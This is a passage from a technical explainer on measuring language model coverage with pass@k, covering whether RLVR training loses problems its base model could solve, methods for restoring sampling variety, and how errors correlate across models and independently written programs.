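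Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems, none from DeepScaleR's training data, and drew 128 samples per problem with the 32,000-token limit. The table shows each trained model's lead over its starting model, a Qwen model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Crossover confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes |
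| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | yes |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | no |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | no |

The two confirmed crossovers lie between about 10 and 60 samples. The losses are real but small, far below the 40 points in the worked example.

Yang recommends drawing as many samples per problem as the largest k of interest, then using the rest of the sampling budget on more problems. In a simulation based on DeepScaleR, a test with 4,000 problems and 128 samples each detected the loss 88% of the time, compared with 49% when the same total number of samples was spread over 1,000 problems.

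### Longer training

ProRL (2025) responded to the claim that RLVR can't widen the range of problems a model solves. It argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and stayed within one domain, usually math. It reported that a model trained for much longer, on several kinds of task, went beyond its starting point. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL described new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

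In Yang's comparison on competition math, long training did not keep ProRL ahead of its starting model. ProRL had the largest first-attempt gain of the four models, but its starting model overtook it after about 25 samples. Similarly, in the Omni-MATH runs by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 kept falling as training continued.

Neither result covers the other domains on which ProRL trained. On 542 programming problems, Yang found no significant loss for ProRL or DeepScaleR up to k = 64 with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 2,000, both fell below their starting model at every k because they reached the limit more often than that model did. The AceReason result also counts against a general rule. Wen and colleagues note that AceReason's developers had reported gains up to k = 1,024, and Yang found AceReason ahead at every k up to 128.

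### The problems that training loses

The losses come from a small number of problems. On the 1,060 competition problems, ProRL's starting model solved 33 that ProRL never solved in 128 samples, while ProRL solved about 11 that its starting model never did. DeepScaleR also lost 33 problems and gained about 12.

Some of these losses are due to chance. A problem that the model solves with probability 1/128 per attempt has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, even if training has not changed the model. But Yang drew thousands more samples for 22 problems that ProRL had lost in an earlier test, and 13 remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

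Training had very different effects on some problems that were equally hard for the starting model. It solved two AIME 2024 problems 14 times each in 128 samples. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On average, training raised the solve rate on hard problems, but on a minority of them the rate fell sharply.

Yang attributes the outcome to how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose that one effect of training is to square all the probabilities and rescale them, as halving the temperature from 1 does. Suppose also that the right answer has a probability of 10% on each of two problems. On the first, a single wrong answer has the other 90%, while on the second, ninety wrong answers have 1% each. Squaring and rescaling lowers the right answer's probability to 1.2% on the first problem and raises it to 53% on the second. The reward for right answers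 then raises both figures, but it may not raise the first enough to make up for the drop.

The outputs fit this account. On the lost problems, over 99% of the trained models' answers were complete and readable, and Yang found no right answers that the scorer had missed. A single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the samples, compared with 32% on other hard problems. In half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer. When a base model repeats one wrong answer and occasionally gives the right one, an evaluator should expect that RLVR might eliminate the right one.

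Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the starting model on nine problems that ProRL could no longer solve, but this helped little. ProRL finished correctly in 17% of attempts overall and never succeeded on five of the problems. A user who tries to repair its answers could therefore have the same difficulty as one who only samples.

### Learning from another model's solutions

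RLVR can reinforce only answers the model itself produces. In distillation, a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, which can include methods the weaker model would hardly ever find by sampling. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two versions of it, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one trained with RLVR. The distilled model stayed well above the base model at every k, while the RLVR model fell below the base model at large k.

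This comparison isn't controlled, because the distilled model learned from a much stronger system and from different data. Yang ran a better-controlled one, training four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and one by supervised fine-tuning on 1,405 worked solutions. The test used 3,000 new problems and went up to k = 4,096, with the full number of samples for the 700 hardest. The base model overtook all four GRPO versions at around 200 samples. At k = 4,096, the GRPO versions solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the fine-tuned model solved 24 more. The order was different on the first attempt, where one GRPO version gained about 23 points over the base model and the fine-tuned model gained 12.

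The GRPO versions were also much more repetitive. In a separate test with 256 samples per problem, the base model gave 18.2 different final answers on average, the fine-tuned model 8.6 and the GRPO versions about four.

Imitation doesn't always widen coverage, though. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 expert demonstrations of how to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 new questions that required two dependent searches, the fine-tuned model solved three that the original had not solved in 64 attempts, but failed to solve seven that the original had. The model may have learned to copy the form of the searches from the 200 examples while losing some of what it already did well.

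### When the starting model is weak

Reinforcement learning adds more when the starting model is bad at a task for a reason that practice can fix. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn programming problems into formal specifications, which state precisely what a correct program must do. The specifications are in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on example solutions and then applied reinforcement learning, which raised the first-attempt success rate on 300 test problems from 18.7% to 65.7%.

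The fine-tuned model did not catch up with the RL model when it got more attempts. With 256 samples per problem, it solved 85.7% of the problems, while the RL model solved 96.3%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved.

Wang and colleagues drew 64 samples per problem from the fine-tuned model and 32 from the RL model, then continued up to 256 only on the problems that were still unsolved. This saves work without biasing the result, because a problem solved in the first 32 samples also counts as solved after 256. The pass@256 figures are therefore direct counts rather than extrapolations from fewer samples.

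The comparison has other limits. The 256-sample test used the fine-tuned model as its baseline and left out the original Qwen model, which solved 14.3% of the problems in four attempts. The fine-tuned model was also still improving, and the gap had shrunk from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256, so it could still overtake the trained model at a much larger k. AI judges also helped decide which specifications to accept, and when two of the researchers reviewed 100 accepted specifications, they found errors in ten.

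Even so, a result of 33 to 1 is far too lopsided to be chance. One likely reason is that a failed specification could still earn partial credit, for example for compiling, so the model could learn from problems it had never solved. For the 27B model, 37% of the groups of specifications contained no full success, but in 88% of those groups the scores still differed enough for the model to learn from them. Another likely reason is that much of the early failure had nothing to do with the individual problems. Almost half of the model's training attempts did not compile at first, but by the end this had fallen to 15.5%. Learning to write valid Lean helps on every problem, unlike learning a trick that works only for one kind of geometry question.

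### Liu's theorem and what it assumes

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that under certain conditions a crossover has to happen. The proof treats a model as a fixed stock of strategies that it uses on all problems. The model picks strategy j with probability w_j, and the strategy then solves problem x with a fixed probability q_xj. The chance of solving the problem in one attempt is

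p_x = Σ w_j q_xj

Let f_j be the average success rate of strategy j over all the problems. In Liu's model, training changes only the weights, and each new weight is proportional to

w_j × exp(τ f_j)

where τ grows as training continues. Strategies that do well on average gain weight, and since the weights must add up to 1, others lose it.

Suppose strategy A always solves 90 of 100 problems, strategy B always solves the other ten, and neither solves any of the other's problems. The base model uses A 80% of the time and B 20%, so it gets 74% of first attempts right. At τ = 4, the trained model uses A 99% of the time and B 1%, which raises the first-attempt score to 89% but lowers p from 0.2 to 0.01 on B's ten problems. With ten samples per problem, the base model solves 99% of the problems and the trained model solves 91%.

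Liu's first assumption is that each strategy is the only route to some of the problems, as A and B are. Any change of weights takes weight from at least one strategy, so it must make some problem harder even if it improves the average. This alone doesn't make the curves cross, because the problems that become harder may still be easy. The second assumption is that the base model's hardest problems depend entirely on strategies whose average success rate is below the model's own. Training then reduces the lowest values of p, which determine pass@k at large k, so the base model must lead once k is large enough. In Liu's simulations, the curves crossed in all 400 cases that met both assumptions and in none of the 400 where the hardest problems could also be solved by a stronger strategy.

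Even when each strategy is the best at some problem, training can shift probability between strategies without making any problem harder. Suppose two specialist strategies each solve their own problem every time, solve the other's 90% of the time, and solve a third problem half the time. A generalist strategy solves each specialist's problem 96% of the time and always solves the third. Shifting probability from both specialists to the generalist in the right proportions makes the third problem much easier and neither of the others harder. Learning to write valid Lean may have been a change of this kind.

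Liu also proves that the curves can cross at most once if training keeps the problems in the same order of difficulty. Yang's two AIME problems, which started with the same success rate and ended at 82% and 0%, show that real training doesn't keep that order, so the curves could in principle cross more than once.

The main limitation of Liu's model is that training can't add a strategy or make an existing one work better, because the values q_xj never change. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve, but that follows only if training changes only the weights on existing strategies. Yue and colleagues and their critics disagree about whether real models learn new strategies, and the theorem can't be used to settle this because it assumes they don't. Liu ran no experiments on language models and checked the theory only against published curves.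 In one of these, for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, the trained model led the base model by 14.9 points at k = 1 and trailed it by 0.8 points at k = 256.

### Agents and larger models

Most of the evidence for a crossover comes from math problems that a model answers in a single turn. An agent works over several turns, using tools and seeing the results before it continues. Zhai and colleagues also trained their search model with GRPO, on the same 200 questions as the fine-tuned version, and tested it with 64 attempts of up to five searches each.

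| 100 questions of each kind | Original model | RL model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| MATH problems without tools | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |

Zhai and colleagues take the first row as proof that reinforcement learning (RL) extends what an agent can do, but the counts are small for such a claim. If training had no real effect, six changed questions would still split at least as unevenly as 5 to 1 about one time in five. Pooling both kinds of search question gives a split of 10 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The table is stronger evidence that RL did not narrow the agent's coverage in these tests than that RL widened it by much.

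*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after GRPO on four interactive tasks, including writing code over several turns and querying databases. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, but this depended on how many turns each attempt could take. With eight attempts and a tight limit on turns, their lead shrank, and on some tasks the starting model did better.

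Zhu and colleagues looked for the reason by giving the trained and base versions of Qwen3-4B the same half-finished attempts. The trained model chose the better next step in only 47% of cases on the coding task and 43% on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before that step, it chose the better one in about two thirds of cases on both tasks. After an inserted mistake, it also finished the coding task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the base model. Training had mainly made the model better at recovering from errors, which takes extra turns.

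Recovery matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a model makes an error it can't recover from on 20% of the steps in a 50-step task. It will complete about one attempt in 70,000. If training halves that error rate to 10%, it will complete about one in 194. The first model can't match the second with any realistic number of samples, even though each successful step was well within its ability. On long tasks, a base model's pass@k can therefore stay near zero for any number of samples a user could afford, and a crossover that exists in theory would have no practical importance.

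The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems are likely to have. The results show no clear trend with size. Yang confirmed crossovers in two 1.5B models but did not confirm them in two 7B models, which were also trained differently from the 1.5B models. Yue and colleagues found a 9-point gap at 32B, but Yang retested a 32B model on other problems and found a gap of about 2 points, which could have been due to chance.

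The evidence for a crossover is strongest in competition math, when RLVR uses all-or-nothing rewards and the starting model already solves most of the problems occasionally. For an agent on long tasks, or a model that has only just learned the format of its answers, the trained version may stay ahead at any number of attempts a user could make. An evaluator with access to both versions can check for a crossover by testing them on the same tasks, with a token limit that both rarely reach and as many turns as the user would have.

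## Test whether variety can be restored

When a model gives the same wrong answer in fifty samples, a user can change the settings or the prompt and try again. A shared failure limits filtering only if it persists after such changes. The easiest change is to raise the temperature, followed by rewording the prompt, asking for several answers at once, and adding a separate planning step. Retraining the model takes the most effort.

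Any of these can make outputs more varied without helping the model solve more tasks, for example by turning fifty identical wrong answers into fifty different wrong ones. Many studies measure only variety, so their results don't show whether filtering would work better.

### Raise the temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, give the standard formula, in which the software first divides each logit by the temperature T. If tokens A and B have probabilities P(A) and P(B) at T = 1, the ratio between them becomes

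(P(A)/P(B))^(1/T)

At T = 2, odds of 100 to 1 shrink to 10 to 1.

Wording varies before ideas do because the model often has several likely words to choose from but may strongly favor one method. Two synonyms with probabilities of 60% and 40% both appear often at T = 1. A method with a probability of 0.1% appears about once in a thousand samples at T = 1 and about once in a hundred at T = 1.5.

But a higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely at every later token. Suppose the 0.1% method is the only one that works, and writing it out takes 500 more tokens, each with a 0.01% chance of a mistake that ruins the answer.

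| Temperature | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the working method | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Chance of finishing without a slip | 95% | 34% | 0.7% |
| Chance that a sample is right | 0.095% | 0.34% | 0.02% |

Real problems show the same rise and fall. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models and three benchmarks. For almost every problem, the success rate had a single peak, either at zero or at some positive temperature. *CarBoN* (2025) found that the best temperature was higher for harder problems and, as with Codex, for larger sample budgets.

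Since the best temperature varies by problem, a user might solve more problems by sampling at several. Wu and colleagues tested this with four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, drawing 1,024 samples per problem at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one sample at zero. The combined samples solved 7.3 percentage points more problems on average than 1,024 samples at 0.6, but there were about twelve times as many of them.

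They also made a fairer comparison, using Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Increasing the number of samples from 1,024 to 13,312 at a temperature of 0.7 solved no more problems, once a GPT-5 judge had rejected answers with faulty reasoning. Spreading slightly fewer than 13,312 samples over the different temperatures solved about two more. This is direct evidence that variety can help when extra samples don't, but it rests on a difference of about two problems.

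Wu and colleagues also describe a problem that the model solved in two of 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. That difference could easily be chance. If the success rate were the same at both temperatures, two successes would both fall at the same temperature half the time.

Orly and colleagues found that the best possible mixture beat any fixed temperature by about 10% at some sample sizes. Most of this advantage disappeared when they tuned the single temperature to the number of samples. To see why, suppose two problems have different best temperatures. A user can draw k samples at a compromise temperature, where each problem has a success rate of c, or k/2 samples at each problem's best temperature, where that problem's success rate is e. If the rates are small and each problem is almost never solved at the other's best temperature, the expected number of successes per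 problem is kc with the compromise and ke/2 with the split. Splitting therefore helps only if e is more than twice c.

Temperature also matters mainly for problems with success rates near 1/k, because the model solves nearly all of the much easier ones and almost none of the much harder ones anyway. With k = 1,000, these rates are between roughly 0.016% and 0.3%. An evaluator should therefore choose the temperature by measuring pass@k at the k of interest. If that is impractical, dividing the samples evenly among several temperatures is a reasonable substitute, since it did only slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature.

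Temperature can't fully reverse the effects of training, as the RLVR models that stayed behind their base models at matched randomness showed.

### Reword the prompt

A prompt changes the probabilities before sampling, so it can make a rare method likely without adding random errors to every sentence. In their critique of the "Artificial Hivemind", Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic. One added the word "creative", and another asked for an original metaphor without clichés. The others asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain, told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery, or told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. The researchers drew 50 answers for each wording from 15 models on 12 topics.

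All five rewordings made the answers' embeddings more varied. One measure was effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the average effective rank within a model from 17.4 to 28.9, and the rank for all models together from 43.7 to 120.2. Longer answers can't explain the increase, because the poet prompt also produced the shortest ones.

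The effect on ideas was weaker. When a language model labeled each answer's main idea, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. These figures exclude answers the labeler couldn't classify, whose share rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

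The experiment measured variety within each wording. A user who combined answers from all six wordings might find more ideas than from any one wording.

### Ask for several answers at once

When a user asks for one joke in fifty separate requests, the model can give its most likely joke every time. If the user asks for five jokes in one output, the model writes each new joke with the earlier ones in its context, and a list that repeated one joke would be an unlikely response. Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 along with their account of typicality bias, also asks the model for a probability for each answer and requires no retraining. The user can then pick an answer at random according to the stated probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

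Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for a list of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, on simple questions with many acceptable answers. The table shows how well up to 50 answers covered the acceptable ones.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 88.6% | 89.8% |
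| The same request, plus probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 79.2% | 68.6% |

Someone who can recognize a good answer has little use for the probabilities the model states, because they can check every answer on the list. The probabilities would matter more to someone who can't, but the model generates them as text, like the answers themselves, and they may not match how often it would give each answer.

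Answers in one list also depend on each other. If the first answer is based on a misreading of the problem, the others may be too. An evaluator should therefore count every answer in a list towards the number the user must check, but treat the whole list as one draw when calculating uncertainty.

### How much prompting recovers

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity in the Olmo 3 models "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". They base this on a test without written reasoning, which restored little variety and lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. But one failed change doesn't rule out others, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording can increase measured variety considerably.

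Schaeffer and colleagues did not test base models, so their results don't show that prompting can restore everything training removed. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a language model labeled features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the labels.

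Asking a tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one conversation, increased variety but never raised it to the base model's level. Story variety increased with model size among base models but mostly decreased with size among tuned models, even with these prompts.

For stories, prompting recovers part of the lost variety. Closing the whole gap might not be worthwhile, because a base model's extra variety includes poor and irrelevant stories. The story and metaphor experiments had no right answers, so they can't show whether more varied prompting solves more tasks.

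### Plan before writing code

The best evidence that more varied ideas can solve more tasks comes from programming. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) found that repeated sampling often changed minor details of a program but kept the same flawed idea, even at high temperatures. To test how much the idea mattered, they had GPT-4o-mini write five solution sketches for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. Success rates for individual sketches moved towards 0% or 100%. Once the model had a sketch, it behaved much like Split, the invented model that either always or never solves a given task, so generating more programs from a bad sketch rarely helped.

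Their method, PlanSearch, varies the ideas in several steps:

1. The model writes a few observations about the problem, typically three to six.
2. The software forms every combination of up to two observations, including the empty one. Five observations give 16 combinations.
3. For each combination, the model derives new observations, and the software combines those in the same way.
4. The model turns each resulting set into a plan, then writes a second plan on the assumption that the first is wrong.
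5. The model converts each plan into pseudocode and then into a Python program.

This usually produces 300 to 400 programs per problem. The researchers also tested a simpler method, IdeaSearch, in which the model writes one idea and then uses a separate call to write a program based on it. The table gives results on LiveCodeBench problems from May to September 2024.

| Model | pass@1, plain | pass@200, plain | pass@200, IdeaSearch | pass@200, PlanSearch |
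|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PlanSearch solved 21 percentage points more problems than the same number of plain samples. An evaluator who drew 200 plain samples and saw that the solve rate barely rose with more samples would have seriously underestimated what a user could get from the model.

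IdeaSearch alone accounted for more than half of the gain for each of the first four models. Some of that may come from reasoning before coding, which can improve answers without making them more varied. However, IdeaSearch did somewhat better than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. PlanSearch barely improved o1-mini, which already reasons at length before it answers. PlanSearch is therefore better evidence about repeated ideas than about how much current reasoning models would gain.

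The comparison holds the number of programs fixed, but PlanSearch makes several model calls for each program. Wang and colleagues report that the method still performed better with equal compute, once the amount was large enough. PlanSearch often lowered pass@1, most notably for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because trying more ideas leaves fewer samples for the most likely one.

They also tested whether the diversity of ideas predicts how much a model gains from more samples. For each problem, GPT-4o-mini classified pairs drawn from up to 40 programs by whether the two programs used similar ideas. The diversity score was the share of pairs classified as not similar. Across models and methods, a higher score went with a larger relative improvement from pass@1 to pass@200.

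The correlation was strong, but it doesn't prove that diversity caused the gain. A method that lowers pass@1 looks better on relative improvement even if pass@200 stays the same. The diversity score also counts wrong ideas, so an evaluator can use it to choose which prompts to test, but not as a substitute for testing them.

### Train for the best of many samples

Ordinary RLVR rewards each answer separately. Developers can instead reward a group of k answers if at least one is right, which makes pass@k the goal of training. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show how this changes what training favors. The benefit of a small increase in a problem's success rate p is proportional to the derivative of pass@k,

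k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

With k = 8, the rate at which pass@k rises with p, the chance that a single answer is right, is 0.06 at p = 0.5 and 6.9 at p = 0.02. A small increase in p therefore raises the reward over a hundred times as much on the harder problem, whereas under the ordinary average reward the two increases would count equally. Training for pass@k thus puts less pressure on the model to give up rare successes for more reliability on easy problems. But the model still learns nothing from a problem if none of its sampled answers are right.

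Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, developed a version called MaxPO. It first credits each answer with the amount by which it beats the best of k − 1 others, so a right answer gets no credit if another is also right. It then subtracts a baseline to make training less noisy. Across five math benchmarks, MaxPO improved pass@256 over an earlier best-of-k method by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It also beat GRPO. However, the researchers would have to compare MaxPO with the base model to show that it prevents a crossover.

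Other methods reward variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to answer under numbered roles, such as "You are role 3", and rewards an answer for differing from its nearest neighbor. An answer must first pass a quality threshold, so the model can't earn the reward with nonsense. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 40 different shades after training, up from about 18 before. Its first-attempt accuracy (pass@1) also rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points across seven general benchmarks. Variety and accuracy can therefore improve together, but pass@1 doesn't measure whether the model solves more tasks after hundreds of attempts.

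*PRISM* (2026) trains a controllable source of variety into the model before reinforcement learning, and reports that this preserves diversity during training on math and code. Springer and colleagues start earlier, adding labels such as topic and type of action to the pretraining documents. They then stop fine-tuning from directly training the model's choice of labels. When answering, the model first writes labels and then a response that fits them. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base model and an ordinary fine-tuned one.

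These methods require access to the model's weights, and adding labels to the pretraining data also means repeating the most expensive stage of training. A user of a hosted model can change only the prompts and sampling settings, so an evaluator can test most of what that user could try.

### A test with a fixed number of samples

An evaluator can take the tasks that a model failed in all fifty attempts and draw two new sets of fifty samples for each task. The control set uses the original prompt throughout, and the spread set uses five prompts with ten samples each. The control is needed because the model will solve some tasks the second time by luck. If a task has a success probability of 0.02 per attempt, the model has a 36% chance of failing all of the first fifty attempts and a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in the next fifty.

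The spread can gain some tasks and lose others, as three invented tasks show.

| Success rate p under each prompt | Chance of a success in 50 samples of the original | Chance of a success with 10 samples of each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for the original, 0.1 for one other, 0 for the rest | 0% | 65% |
| 0.05 for the original, 0 for the others | 92% | 40% |
| 0.02 for all five | 64% | 64% |

With m prompts and k/m samples for each, the chance that every sample fails is

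[(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_m)]^(k/m)

This is the geometric mean of (1 − p₁)^k to (1 − p_m)^k, the failure rates from drawing all k samples with a single prompt. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so spreading the samples across prompts fails no more often, on average, than picking one prompt at random and using it for every sample. Spreading can still do worse than using only the best prompt, but the user rarely knows in advance which one that is.

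The evaluator should write the prompts before seeing any results. They could paraphrase the task in one prompt, ask for an unusual method in another, and ask for a plan before the answer in a third. None should contain a hint, since that would test whether the model can use information it was given. Both groups need the same temperature, token limit and scorer. If some prompts take several calls or produce much longer outputs, the evaluator should also report the number of tokens, because equal numbers of answers may take very different amounts of compute.

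The evaluator then counts the tasks that only one group solved. If the spread alone solves nine tasks and the control alone solves one, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. This result would mean that at least some of the original failures depended on the prompt, and that pass@50 for that prompt understates what a user could get with fifty samples.

Grouping the wrong answers by meaning helps to explain a negative result. If the five prompts produced the same wrong answer as before, the model never tried anything else, and other prompts might still succeed. Many different wrong answers would make it less likely that the failure comes from one repeated idea and more likely that the model lacks the ability. Even then, the average success rate across the five prompts could be as high as about 6% (the 95% upper bound after fifty failures), and a user could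 still turn to another model.

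## Check whether other models fail on the same tasks

When a model keeps failing at a task, switching to another helps only if the second model succeeds where the first fails. Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors overlapped by only 9.6% in one pair of models, which suggests that switching can work. But some tasks are hard for every model, and models from different companies may be trained on much of the same text, so their failures may coincide more often than by chance.

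### Programs that failed together

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. The method would be very reliable if the versions failed independently, because two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs would then fail together once in a million.

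Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

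Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests.

Voting still helped, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The published counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would fail together on about 37 tests in a million, compared with 702 failures for an average single program. With independent failures, the figure for three programs would have been about one.

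Several students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. But programs that share a mistake don't always fail together, and the cosine mistake made two or more programs fail on the same test only eight times. Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other kinds of program.

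Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separately written programs would fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on a given input. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + Var(θ)

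If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be the first term alone. The actual rate is higher unless every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

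If some tasks are harder than others, different models or programs would tend to fail on the same tasks even if they had nothing else in common. Two samples from one model are correlated for the same mathematical reason when the task is chosen at random. Similar training can make models fail together more often.

Eckhardt and Lee also show that adding voters can make a vote worse. If 60% of all programs would fail on some input, then a majority of nine randomly chosen programs will fail on it 73% of the time. But all nine will fail only 1% of the time, so someone who could recognize the right output would almost always find it.

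### Different models, the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) looks for shared errors in over 350 models. Most of its data comes from multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counts how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
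|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often in their errors. On Helm, agreement was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points higher when they came from the same company. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7, and a shared architecture added 8. A user who switches from one company's strong model to another's may therefore meet many of the same errors.

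Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Faulty questions also inflate the agreement. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same option marked wrong. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions are rare, but they could make up a growing share of the remaining "errors" as models improve, which would raise agreement among the best models even if they shared no weaknesses.

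Kim and colleagues calculated the agreement rate only from questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question. If both models fail, a user who can recognize a right answer has none to choose, whether or not the wrong answers match. Matching errors are more dangerous for a user who treats agreement as confirmation.

Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring joint failure by simulating hiring. Twenty firms each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not every shared rejection was an error.

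### What a panel of models is worth in a vote

The effective number of votes expresses the cost of correlated errors to a panel. Suppose n models are each right on a share m of the tasks, and the average correlation between their errors is r. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of models that are right on a random task:

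m(1 − m)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the models erred independently, r would be 0 and the variance would be m(1 − m)/n. The effective number of votes, n_eff, is the number of independent models that would have the same variance as the real panel. Setting m(1 − m)/n_eff equal to the expression above gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, so

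n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the effective number of independent votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time.

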